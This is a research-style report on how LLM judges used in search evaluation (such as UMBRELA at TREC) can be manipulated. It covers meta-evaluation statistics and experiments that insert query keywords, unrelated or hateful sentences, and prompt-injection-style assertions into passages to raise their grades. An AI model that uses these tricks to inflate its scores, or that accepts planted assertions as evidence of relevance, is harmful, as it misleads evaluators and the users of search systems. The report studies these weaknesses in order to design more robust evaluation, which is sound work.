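# Manipulation of language-model judges in search evaluation, and evaluation protocols that resist it

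## How search systems are scored and where a language model takes the assessor's place

Search evaluation measures how well a search engine's results serve its users. Since the 1960s, researchers have done much of this work in the laboratory. They fix a set of documents and a set of queries, have people called relevance assessors decide which documents answer which queries, and score each search system by how near the top it places the documents the assessors chose. Assessors read slowly and cost money, and large language models, usually called LLM judges in this role, have taken over part of their work. Microsoft's Bing has used such models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022, as Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues note in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024).

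Anyone who has an LLM judge's model and instructions can compute its grades before an evaluation, as often as they like, whereas a human assessor's opinion becomes known only afterward. A website owner can therefore reword a page, or a developer can tune a search system, until the grade rises, even if the results are no more useful. Researchers have begun to measure how large these gains can be and to look for evaluation protocols that would prevent them.

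### Test collections, runs and pools

A laboratory evaluation uses a fixed test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and relevance labels that record how well a document answers a query. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation campaign that the US standards institute NIST has run every year since 1991. Each participating team submits one or more runs. A run is the complete output of one system, with a ranked list of documents for every query. If two runs on the same collection get different scores, researchers treat the higher-scoring system as the better one.

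Assessors cannot label every passage for every query. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for documents and then write an answer from them, used about 113.5 million passages and 301 queries. Labeling a random sample would not help either, because relevant documents are so rare. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains in its overview of TREC's Covid-19 collection that a random sample small enough to label would be expected to contain none.

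TREC relies on pooling instead. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes the procedure from inside NIST. The organisers take the top-ranked documents for a query from each participating system, merge them into one pool, and give the pool to an assessor, traditionally the person who thought up the query. Scoring then treats every document outside the pool as not relevant. This assumes that enough good systems, each searching in its own way, should together find most of the relevant documents, as *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) still describes pooling as the standard method, though a laborious and costly one. Pooling also limits what an attacker can do, because editing a page can affect its label only if at least one system ranks the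 page high enough for the judge to see it.

Soboroff estimates that a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks, plus the training, supervision and software they need. In the 2024 track, NIST's assessors judged passages for 27 of the 301 queries entirely by hand, and the pools for those 27 averaged about 330 passages each. They judged about 60 more queries with some help from a language model, and the rest got no human labels.

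### How a language model gives the labels

TREC assessors commonly grade a passage from 0 to 3. A passage unrelated to the query gets 0, and one that seems related but does not answer it gets 1. A passage gets 2 if it contains some answer, though the answer may be unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.

UMBRELA is an open-source LLM judge that uses this same scale. With it Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, reproduced a relevance assessor that Microsoft had described for Bing without releasing any reusable software. It handles one query and one passage at a time. A program inserts both texts into a fixed set of instructions, the prompt, and sends the whole to a language model, which in the original was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt defines the four grades and then divides the task into steps:

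1. consider what the searcher probably wanted;
2. measure how well the passage matches that intent;
3. measure how trustworthy the passage is;
4. weigh these aspects and settle on one grade.

The prompt contains no worked examples, and the developers set the model's temperature, which governs the randomness of its output, to 0. The model returns only an integer, which the program stores as the label for that pair before going on to the next passage in the pool. The rest of the evaluation runs exactly as it would with human labels.

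Parts of this design make it easier for someone to obtain a higher grade. The prompt has slots only for the query and the passage, so the model has to estimate trustworthiness largely from wording that the passage's author controls. The passage also enters the same prompt as the instructions for judging it. The prompt is public, and Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, reprinted it in full and ran it unchanged on four other models, the smallest of which has under a billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own hardware. A developer with access to GPT-4o could therefore compute very nearly the grades that the organisers would later assign.

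Such a judge is useful because it can label many passages. In the 2024 track, UMBRELA graded the pools of all 301 queries, averaging 360 passages each, for a total of roughly 108,000 labels. Human assessors produced about 9,000 labels fully manually. UMBRELA ranked the competing systems in much the same order as the assessors did, but agreed with them less well on individual passages.

For the 2025 track, the TREC organisers replaced the single model with a group that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models, and used a scale from 0 to 4 (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The queries were now short paragraphs with several parts. The organisers split each query into sub-questions, and a passage's grade depended on how many of them it covered. Human assessors labelled passages for 22 of the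 105 queries.

### From labels to a score

To turn labels into a score for a ranking, evaluators most often use normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It rewards a system for finding relevant documents and rewards it more for placing them high. Each document contributes its label, divided by a number that grows with its rank:

DCG = sum over ranks i of label(i) / log₂(i + 1)

The divisor is 1 at rank 1, about 1.58 at rank 2 and 2 at rank 3. The evaluator then computes the same sum for the best possible ordering of the judged documents, the ideal DCG, and divides:

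nDCG = DCG / ideal DCG

The result lies between 0 and 1. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) calls this version standard. A common variant, given for example in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022), replaces the label with 2^label − 1, which widens the gap between a 3 and a 2. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

In a constructed example, a query has a pool of three passages, A, B and C, which a human assessor labels 3, 0 and 2. System X ranks them in the order A, B, C, so its DCG is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4. The ideal order is A, C, B, with a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26. System X therefore scores 4/4.26, or about 0.94 (0.96 under the variant). System Y uses the ideal order and scores 1.00.

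Now someone edits passage B so that an LLM judge grades it 3, though a person reading it still learns nothing about the query. The labels become 3, 3 and 2, which makes A, B, C the ideal order, so system X scores 1.00. System Y, which correctly ranked B last, falls to 0.98.

| System | Order | nDCG with B graded 0 | nDCG with B graded 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Y | A, C, B | 1.00 | 0.98 |

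The users of system X have gained nothing, and the wrong system now scores highest. The rise is only 0.06 because the pool is so small. If the pool held a fourth passage, also worth a 3, that system X had missed, and scoring still covered only the top three ranks, system X would start at 0.68 and the edit to B would raise its score to 0.92.

### Comparing two orderings of the same systems

Researchers test an LLM judge by a procedure called meta-evaluation: they score the same runs once with human labels and once with the judge's labels, and see whether the systems come out in the same order. The usual measure of agreement between the orderings is Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both orderings prefer the same system and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

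tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical orderings give a tau of 1 and opposite orderings give −1. When there are no ties, C + D is the total number of pairs, P, so tau = 1 − 2D/P, and the share of pairs that the two orderings rank differently is (1 − tau)/2. This share is usually easier to interpret than tau. A tau of 0.9 means that the judge and the humans disagree on one pair in twenty, and a tau of 0 means that they disagree on half. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) found a tau of 0.84 between UMBRELA and human assessors for 60 systems from the 2024 track, which means that the two disagreed on 8% of pairs, or about 140 of 1,770.

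Tau counts every pair equally, whether it involves the two best systems or the two worst. If a cheating system moved from last place to first among 60 and the others kept their order, it would reverse 59 of the 1,770 pairs, and tau would still be 0.93.

### When the system writes an answer

Many search systems now return more than a list of results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages, then has a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. In the 2025 TREC RAG track, answers could be up to 400 words long. nDCG can score the search step but not the written answer.

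Evaluators score the text of an answer using nuggets, each of which is a fact, or a question with its answer, that a good response should contain. The 2025 track sorted nuggets into vital ones, which a full answer has to include, and useful ones, labelled "okay". Evaluators recorded whether an answer supported each nugget fully, partially or not at all, and the main score was the share of vital nuggets with full support. In the organisers' example, a query about sport and society has three vital nuggets among those shown: the inequality of athletes' pay, the national pride that international events foster, and the influence of business on pay and media rights. The sample answer fully supports only the first, so it would score one third on these nuggets. A separate check compares each sentence of an answer with the passage it cites.

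Language models do much of this work too. In 2025, several models proposed nuggets from the relevant documents, and GPT-4.1 merged the proposals and matched the merged nuggets against the answers. Upadhyay and colleagues also describe a setting in which NIST's assessors edited the nuggets, and a fully checked setting in which the assessors also did the matching.

Developers have much more room to influence the judge in RAG than in a ranking task, because their system writes the text the judge reads instead of only choosing and ordering passages that other people wrote. The list of nuggets also amounts to an answer key, which would greatly help anyone who could see or guess it.

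### Who can raise a score, and what counts as manipulation

Three kinds of actor can push a judge's score up, and they control different things.

A document's author controls only its wording. Website owners have long stuffed their pages with popular search terms to rise in the results, and the same practice can affect a language-model judge. The documents in a finished test collection no longer change, so an author who edits a page today cannot alter its label. For live search, however, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) point out in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that Microsoft retrains parts of Bing on labels from a language model. A page that receives an undeserved label could in principle affect the ranking that other users see.

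The developer of a competing system controls which passages appear and in what order, and in RAG also writes the system that produces the answer. Developers also know far more than website owners about how the evaluation works. Balog and colleagues cite a run that Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz described. Its makers built it to test the 2024 track's public judge, and it ranked 5th under automatic evaluation but 28th under human assessment.

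A developer can also inflate a score without meaning to. Dietz and colleagues call this unintentional contamination. They say it can happen when a team trains on data labelled by a similar model, uses a similar prompt to rank its results, or relies on the same rules of thumb as the judge. Such a team has honest reasons for its choices. When Dietz and colleagues used UMBRELA to reorder the results of the 2024 systems, the results improved according to human assessors too.

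Manipulation is therefore best defined as a change to a document or system, whatever its intent, that raises the judge's score without an equal gain in human-judged quality. A change may help users a little and raise the score a lot, in which case the excess is misleading. In one experiment, researchers inserted the words of the query at random places in non-relevant passages. Most of the language models tested showed some tendency to accept such passages as relevant, though the added words told a reader nothing.

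An evaluation is circular when the system uses the same signal as the judge that scores it. This can happen because searching and judging are, as Soboroff argues, the same task of predicting whether a document is relevant to a query. Dietz and colleagues give the example of BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. If evaluators declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would score perfectly by definition, and the circularity would be obvious. The problem is the same when the system and the judge both use a language model, but it is much harder to spot because the system's developers may have built it without knowing anything about the judge.

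A language-model judge can make mistakes without anyone manipulating it. One query in the 2024 track was about how individuals should dispose of electronic devices. UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the NIST assessor marked it not relevant. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that the model interpreted "electronic device" more broadly than the assessor did. In another disagreement, the researchers sided with UMBRELA. For a query about high cancer rates "on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document on people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, which UMBRELA rejected.

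All of these can look the same in the data, as a grade of 3 where a person would have given 0. A single wrong grade therefore doesn't show that the judge was manipulated. Showing that requires comparing the judge's scores before and after a change and having people assess both versions, which is the expensive part.

### The open question of 2025

Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that early studies had shown LLM judges could be manipulated, but that how far this weakness extended across models, attack strategies and retrieval tasks "remains largely unknown". They asked what specific vulnerabilities LLM judges have, how these vary across models and evaluation settings, and how to design evaluation protocols that withstand manipulation, so that scores remain a trustworthy measure of performance. Their own experiments did not test these questions but dealt with related ones, including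 whether judges favour systems that also rank with a language model.

The question is deliberately broad because results from one setting may not hold in another. A trick that works on one model may fail on its successor, and a judge that resists clumsy edits to a passage may still be easy to manipulate for a developer who has its prompt. Results for grading passages also don't necessarily apply to matching nuggets.

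Early advice on protocols differs on whether to disclose the details of an LLM judge. Balog and colleagues want researchers to report the exact model version and prompt behind every judge, so that results can be reproduced. Dietz and colleagues want campaigns such as TREC to keep both from developers, who could otherwise tune their systems to the judge. A campaign can meet both demands only if it discloses the details after developers have submitted their runs.

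## Studies of agreement with human assessors, and why they do not test for manipulation

Most of the evidence for trusting LLM judges comes from meta-evaluation, which compares a judge's ranking of search systems with the ranking from human assessors. The two usually agree closely, and some researchers have concluded that models can replace human assessors. Others dispute this, partly because agreement is weaker among the best systems. Nearly all the runs in these comparisons also came from teams that were not trying to exploit the judge, so even a larger sample of such runs would show little about whether the judge can be manipulated.

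### The case for replacing human labels

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. It used 63 runs submitted to TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, which compares systems for passage search. Human assessors had already graded 10,828 passages for the track's 53 questions, and the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, grade them again. This cost $111.90, about one cent per label, whereas another team had paid 25 cents per human label on a similar task. The same run came first under both sets of labels. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) gives a tau of 0.86 for nDCG over the top ten results, which means that the model's labels and the assessors' labels ranked 7% of pairs of systems in the opposite order.

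They agreed much less on individual passages. If the top two grades count as relevant and the bottom two as not relevant, GPT-3.5 matched the assessors on 69.9% of passages. But most passages were not relevant, so two judges who gave out labels at random in the same proportions would have matched on 59.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

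kappa = (0.699 − 0.592) / (1 − 0.592) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Faggioli and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which two sets of human judgments had a kappa of 0.52. GPT-3.5 rejected 58% of the passages that the assessors had called relevant.

A judge this inaccurate can still rank systems nearly correctly, because a system's score is an average over many passages and dozens of queries. When the judge wrongly rejects a passage, every system that found it loses credit, and over enough queries all the systems lose about the same amount. Faggioli and colleagues note that human assessors also disagree with one another, and that this usually does not affect an evaluation unless the disagreements have a systematic cause.

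TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation provided a larger test, with 77 runs from 19 teams. The queries were new, so the model could not have seen their labels in training. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compares four ways of producing the labels:

1. NIST's assessors judged the passages entirely by hand.
2. UMBRELA filtered the passages first, and assessors judged those that remained.
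3. UMBRELA proposed labels, and assessors revised them.
4. UMBRELA did all the labelling.

Tau between the first and the last of these was 0.89, but only about 0.55 when the researchers compared the systems on one query at a time, which again shows how much averaging over queries raises the correlation. Human help did not bring the ranking closer to the fully manual one. The researchers, some of whom had built UMBRELA, concluded that its labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring a run's overall effectiveness. NIST listed the study in its online publications in July 2025, with an abstract by Upadhyay and colleagues that has the same 77 runs and the same conclusion.

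Results with other models have mostly been similar. Farzi and Dietz found that UMBRELA performed about as well with DeepSeek V3 as with GPT-4o, slightly worse with Llama-3.3-70B, and worse still with smaller models. For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues compared labels from their group of models with labels from NIST's assessors on 46 runs and 22 queries. They call the automatic labels a reliable substitute for human ones when scoring whole runs, though less consistent on single queries.

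Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a model that its developer, TypeSafe AI, presented in September 2026. Jev chooses among fixed options and does not write text, which makes it much cheaper to run than a leading language model. On two expert-labelled collections, with 15 and 16 systems, tau was between 0.90 and 0.93. Jev's labels exactly matched the experts' for 55% of the documents in one collection and 65% in the other. However, the systems were not very varied. Eight of the 15 in the first collection were versions of BM25, an older word-matching formula, with different settings or different parts of the documents indexed.

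### How weak systems raise the correlation

The choice of systems matters because easy distinctions can raise a judge's tau. Suppose that human labels rank four strong systems in the order A, B, C, D, and that a judge ranks them B, D, A, C. The judge has reversed three of the six pairs (A and B, A and D, C and D), so tau is 0. If six poor systems are added, and the assessors and the judge both place them at the bottom in the same order, the judge has reversed only three of 45 pairs, and tau rises to 1 − 6/45, or 0.87. With sixteen poor systems, tau would be 0.97, but the judge would still be no use for choosing among the four strong systems.

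Clarke and Dietz, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, looked for this effect in the 2024 data. Removing the weakest 15 of 75 systems lowered tau only slightly, to 0.84. But tau was 0.51 among the top 20 systems and 0.56 among the top 15, which means that UMBRELA and the assessors ordered more than a fifth of the pairs of systems differently. The system UMBRELA ranked first was fifth under human labels, and the assessors' top system was sixth under UMBRELA. Clarke and Dietz consider this a serious weakness because researchers often reuse a test collection to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

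They also acknowledge that some of the disagreement could be noise, since assessors had judged only 27 queries by hand and the published comparison had no error bars. Strong systems tend to have similar scores, and a second team of human assessors might also have ranked them differently. The 2024 study had no second set of human labels to check this, as its authors admit. The figure of 0.51 therefore shows that UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about the leading systems, but not that UMBRELA did worse than a second human team would have.

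The 2025 results, from newer models, show a similar pattern. The same ten runs take the top ten places under human and automatic labels, and the same two come first and second. But the two sets of labels order 11 of the 45 pairs among these ten runs differently, which again gives a tau of 0.51. One run falls from fourth under human labels to eighth under automatic ones, and another rises from ninth to fifth. Some of the other changes mean little, because the runs in sixth and seventh place under human labels are only 0.0001 apart.

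### Significance tests and lenient grades

Researchers usually run a significance test to estimate how easily chance alone could have produced a difference between two systems' scores. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined whether these tests give the same results with a model's labels as with human ones. They used runs from the Deep Learning track for 2019 to 2023, where some queries had human labels and others had labels from GPT-4, now an old model. When runs were ranked by nDCG, tau between the ranking from human labels and the ranking from GPT-4 labels was between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the year. But in every year, some runs moved by more than five places, and the largest shifts exceeded 40 places.

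Significance tests on GPT-4's labels often disagreed with tests on human labels. Otero and colleagues found that, with nDCG, between 54% and 94% of the pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels did so under GPT-4's labels. They call these false positives. One reason for the high rate is that GPT-4 had labelled many more queries, and a test on more queries can detect smaller differences. When the researchers used equal numbers of queries, the rate fell to between 36% and 67%. There were also errors in the other direction, as between 6% and 17% of the differences that were significant under human labels were not significant under GPT-4's.

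It is hard to know how many of these conflicting results are due to GPT-4, because the human and GPT-4 labels were for different queries. Two groups of human assessors working on separate queries would also have produced some conflicting results, and Otero and colleagues do not report how many. Faggioli and colleagues used the same questions for both sets of labels and found a difference in the opposite direction. With nDCG, 74% of pairs differed significantly under human labels but only 69% under GPT-3.5's. The only finding common to both studies is that a researcher who relied on a model's labels would sometimes reach a different conclusion about which improvements were real.

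Judges can also be too lenient. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B). The models graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks from 0 to 3, using variations of UMBRELA's prompt. Between 45% and 67% of their grades were higher than the assessor's, and 5% to 12% were lower. On average, their grades were too high by 0.46 to 0.90 of a grade. Most of these errors were moderate, in that the models often gave a non-relevant passage a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

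The models' confidence did not distinguish their errors from their correct labels. When Qwen-3-8B labelled 2019 passages as relevant, it assigned that label an average probability of 0.977 when it was correct and 0.976 when it was wrong. An organiser therefore could not find the inflated grades by having a person check only the uncertain ones.

Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the better of two passages whose human grades differed, and showed them each pair in both orders. The model's choice changed with the order in 24% to 45% of cases. When it chose the same passage both times, it was right at least 85% of the time. The models could therefore often recognise the better passage but were inconsistent when the difference was harder to see.

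If a judge were equally lenient to every system, their order would mostly stay the same, but Yu and colleagues found that leniency depended partly on a passage's form. When another model rewrote passages without changing their meaning, all four judges tended to give the shortened versions lower grades. Lengthened versions of passages that had started with low grades tended to receive higher grades. A system that tends to return long passages could therefore score higher without being more useful.

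These four models are far smaller than those that TREC uses, and larger models do not all err in the same direction. With GPT-4o, UMBRELA was more lenient than NIST's assessors. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found that some models called too many documents relevant, while larger, newer ones were too strict.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether models that label a document correctly do so for the right reason. They used 120 queries from an older collection of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text, and asked models to select the same text. The models' selections often differed considerably from the assessors', especially when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A meta-evaluation that checks only labels would count a model as correct even if it selected the wrong text. If something other than the relevant text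 led the model to its label, a page's author might be able to add that feature to a page with no relevant text and have it labelled relevant.

### Why agreement on past runs is not enough

A tau of 0.89 measures agreement on one particular set of runs. It can be that high despite many wrong labels because errors spread across the systems mostly cancel out. They stop cancelling once someone optimises a system against the judge. A developer who keeps only the changes that raise the judge's score will keep some that help users and some that the judge merely overrates, so the judge's errors accumulate in that developer's favour.

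This can happen through selection alone. Suppose a developer produces 100 equally useful versions of a system, and the judge's scores for them differ only through random error, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about 0.025 above that version's true value. In the 2025 track's automatic scores, a gain of that size would have moved the eighth-placed run to fifth. The developer in this example knows nothing about how the judge works, and a developer who did could search for larger errors.

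A meta-evaluation could detect the problem only if it included runs built this way, and even then tau might barely change. The 2024 data included the run that fell from 5th place to 28th under human labels, and the overall tau was still 0.89. Clarke and Dietz note that only a few of the other systems used anything like an LLM judge to rank their results. When they simulated a track in which every system did so, agreement with the assessors fell sharply. They expect the same to happen in practice as developers adopt these components.

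The documents in these studies have the same limitation. The Wikipedia articles that Saha and colleagues used, for example, date from 2008, when no author had reason to write for a language-model judge. High agreement on such pages is weak evidence of agreement on pages that someone has edited to get a better grade. A judge that agrees poorly with people on ordinary runs and documents is probably not worth using, so meta-evaluation is still a sensible first test. But two judges with the same tau could differ greatly in how easily a developer or an author can manipulate them.

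### What defenders of LLM judges can reply

The best reply is that human labels also have serious faults and that there are never enough of them. Faggioli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ellen Voorhees, in which two sets of human labels for the same runs produced rankings with a tau of 0.90. UMBRELA's 0.89 is about as high, though the comparison is rough because Voorhees used a different collection and a different measure, mean average precision. Models also do not get tired, and the previous passage does not affect how they grade the next one. Because meta-evaluation treats the human label as correct, it counts a disagreement against the model even when the assessor made the mistake. Faggioli and colleagues note that such a test could never show that a model had become better than people at judging relevance.

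The other half of the reply is that human judging is expensive. For one older TREC collection with 50 queries, assessors spent more than 700 hours judging about 86,000 documents, at a cost of about $15,000. In 2024, UMBRELA labelled passages for all 301 queries, while assessors judged 27 entirely by hand. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so using all 301 reduces it to about 30% of what it would be with 27. When honest systems differ only slightly, this gain in precision may well outweigh the model's mistakes.

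Extra queries reduce only random error. If a system wins undeserved credit on every query, averaging over more queries preserves its advantage while reducing the noise around it, which makes the false lead more likely to pass a significance test. Human disagreement is also less of a danger than an equal amount of model error, because a developer cannot consult the assessors in advance.

Upadhyay and colleagues limited their 2024 claim to academic evaluations like TREC's. Clarke and Dietz accept that most participants in these mean well but, unlike Upadhyay and colleagues, do not think good intentions are enough, because even a well-meaning team could undermine an evaluation by accident. They also agree with Faggioli and colleagues, who argued in 2023 against giving up human assessment, despite finding a high tau themselves, because search systems exist to serve people and only people can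 say whether the results are useful.

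## Experiments that alter the documents being judged

A judge's agreement with assessors on ordinary passages doesn't show how it would grade a passage edited to raise its grade. Researchers can test this by taking a passage whose correct grade they know, adding text that should not make it more useful, and having the judge grade the new version.

Most of these experiments add one of three kinds of text. Keyword insertion adds the query, or its separate words, to a passage that does not answer it. Sentence insertion adds unrelated text to a passage that does answer the query. Instruction insertion adds text meant for the judge, telling it to give a high grade or asserting that the passage deserves one. Security researchers call this last kind prompt injection. A website owner could do any of the three without access to the judge.

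### Query words in passages that do not answer the query

Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) began with unaltered text in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They had nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, all now old, grade 4,222 passages from TREC's 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks, which NIST's assessors had already graded. The assessors had labelled 33% of the passages relevant, but with the simplest prompt GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ labelled 84% relevant. Depending on the model and prompt, the five best models were correct in 82% to 98% of their "not relevant" labels, but in only 39% to 69% of their "relevant" labels.

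For all nine models, the passages they wrongly accepted tended to contain more of the query's words than the passages they correctly rejected. For GPT-4o, the averages were 81% and 71% of the query's words. In one case, GPT-4 accepted a passage for a query about the role of a business architect, although the passage only listed questions and headings about the job, without answers.

This pattern could have had other causes, so Alaofi and colleagues ran an experiment with two kinds of starting passage. The first was a string of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of English texts, with a new string for each of the 53 queries from 2021. The second was a real passage that a search system had retrieved for the query but that both the assessor and the model had rejected. They sampled 50 of these real passages for each combination of model and prompt. They then inserted either the whole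 query at a random place or each of its words at a separate random place. In a further test, they added a sentence before the passage claiming that the passage fully answered the query.

The correct grade was always 0, so a judge's average grade is also its average error. The table gives these averages over three prompts, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Judge | Query in random words | Query in a rejected passage | Assertion before random words | Assertion before a rejected passage |
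|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Command-R | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.36 | 1.65 |
| Command-R+ | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

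GPT-4o resisted the manipulations best. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Llama 3 70B gave higher grades than the 8B version to random words that contained the query. The larger models except Command-R+ handled the assertion better than the query. Claude-3 Haiku's figures on random words are less reliable than the rest because a fifth of its answers in the query test and about half in the assertion test contained no usable grade.

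The prompt also affected the grades. With the simplest prompt, which defined the four grades and asked for a number, GPT-4 gave a grade above 0 to 30% of the random-word passages that contained the query, and the top grade to about 26% (roughly 14 of 53). When the prompt also asked for an explanation, 17% received a grade above 0. A third prompt, which asked the model to consider the searcher's intent and the page's trustworthiness, reduced this to 11%.

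The results on random words are the easiest to interpret, because GPT-4 gave every one of those passages a 0 before the insertion, and adding a query could not have made them useful. The rejected passages are a weaker test. Each started at the lowest grade, so its grade could only rise, and the researchers did not insert neutral words for comparison. Some of the increase might therefore have come from disrupting the text rather than from the query.

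Alaofi and colleagues then checked whether the judges that agreed best with assessors were also the hardest to fool. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, judges with a higher Cohen's kappa tended to have a lower average error, with a correlation of −0.68 for keyword insertion and −0.58 for the assertion. The squares of these correlations are 0.46 and 0.34, so agreement accounts for less than half of the variation in how easily a judge was fooled.

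### Later tests of the keyword effect

Yu and colleagues repeated the keyword test in 2026 on the four small open-weight models whose leniency they had measured. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessor and the model had rejected. The sentence was either the query itself, a sentence that contained all the query's main words but gave no information about the subject, or a correct answer to the query that used none of those words.

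The third version, which added a real answer, should have raised the grade the most because it was the only one that helped a reader. Most of the models gave it a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. Inserting the query itself often produced a 3, and Gemma-3-4B gave the top grade to most of the passages that contained it. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were relatively robust. When the added sentence only listed the query's words, Qwen left most passages at 0, whereas Gemma graded them about as highly as the passages with a real answer. The experiment shows that some judges reward repeating the query more than answering it, but the four models differ too much to support a general claim about small models.

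In a third study, Saha and colleagues concluded that matching words did not strongly drive the model's errors, which seems to contradict what Alaofi and colleagues had found. They took Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked among the top 100 but assessors had rejected, and had Llama-3.1-8B estimate how likely each one was to be relevant. The model wrongly accepted about 70% of them. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the articles' scores from BM25, the older word-matching formula, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for the two years of queries.

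Both findings can be true. Saha and colleagues did not alter the articles, which had all ranked highly in searches, so most of them probably shared many words with the query. If nearly every article contains the query's words, differences in word matching can't explain much about which ones the model accepts. Their result shows that this model made many errors for other reasons. It does not show what would happen if someone added the query to a page that lacked it.

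### Unrelated sentences in passages that answer the query

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, examined a different danger. An attacker might want to show people an advertisement or a false claim and could do so by placing it inside a page that answers their query. The two researchers used queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and tested three kinds of model that a page meets on its way through a search system and its evaluation:

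- five retrievers, which turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to the query's;
- four rerankers, which reorder the results of a first, cheaper search;
- two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with the simplest of the prompts that Alaofi and colleagues had used.

For keyword insertion, they added the query or its main words to random web passages and to passages of scrambled words. For sentence insertion, they took the passage that each model scored highest for a query and added a random sentence from another web page. They varied the position of the insertion and repeated it up to three times for keywords and twice for sentences. An insertion succeeded against a retriever or reranker if the altered passage ranked first or, by a looser measure, in the top five. It succeeded against a judge if the judge rated the passage 3 or, by the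 looser measure, 2 or 3.

Keyword insertion had almost no effect on GPT-4o. In every condition, it gave a 3 to at most 0.2% of the altered passages and a 2 or above to at most 1%. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 3 to at most 0.8%. Its one odd weakness was giving a 2 or above to 22.3% of scrambled passages with the query's main words at the end. Tamber and Lin have no explanation for this.

The retrievers and rerankers were much easier to fool. When a scrambled passage began with three copies of the query, the retrievers ranked it first for 23% to 48% of queries, and the rerankers did so for 20% to 39%. Keyword insertion could therefore bring a worthless passage into the pool, where a judge like GPT-4o would probably reject it but a weaker one might not.

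Sentence insertion appears far more successful. With one random sentence at the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o graded 53% of the altered passages as 3 and 98% as 2 or higher. With the sentence in the middle or at the end, it graded about 31% as 3. A second sentence at the start did not lower the grades, and the share graded 3 rose slightly, to 56%. Llama-3.1-8B was stricter and graded 13% to 25% of the passages as 3, depending on the position and number of sentences.

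These percentages measure something different from those for keyword insertion. The passage answered the query before the change and usually still did afterward, so an insertion counted as successful if the grade merely stayed high. A grade of 2 also allows for an answer buried in other material, which describes many of these passages, so the looser measure may count correct grades as successful attacks. Only the grades of 3 are doubtful, and even there a human assessor might overlook one stray sentence in a passage that contains the exact answer. Tamber and Lin did not have people grade the altered passages.

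Inserting a sentence into a passage that is already relevant is not clearly manipulation under this report's definition, because the score does not rise. It is still a problem for users, who may read a harmful sentence in a result with a top grade. When the researchers inserted hateful sentences, GPT-4o gave 41% of the passages a grade of 3, compared with 63% when they inserted random sentences of similar length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were nearly the same, at 27% and 28%.

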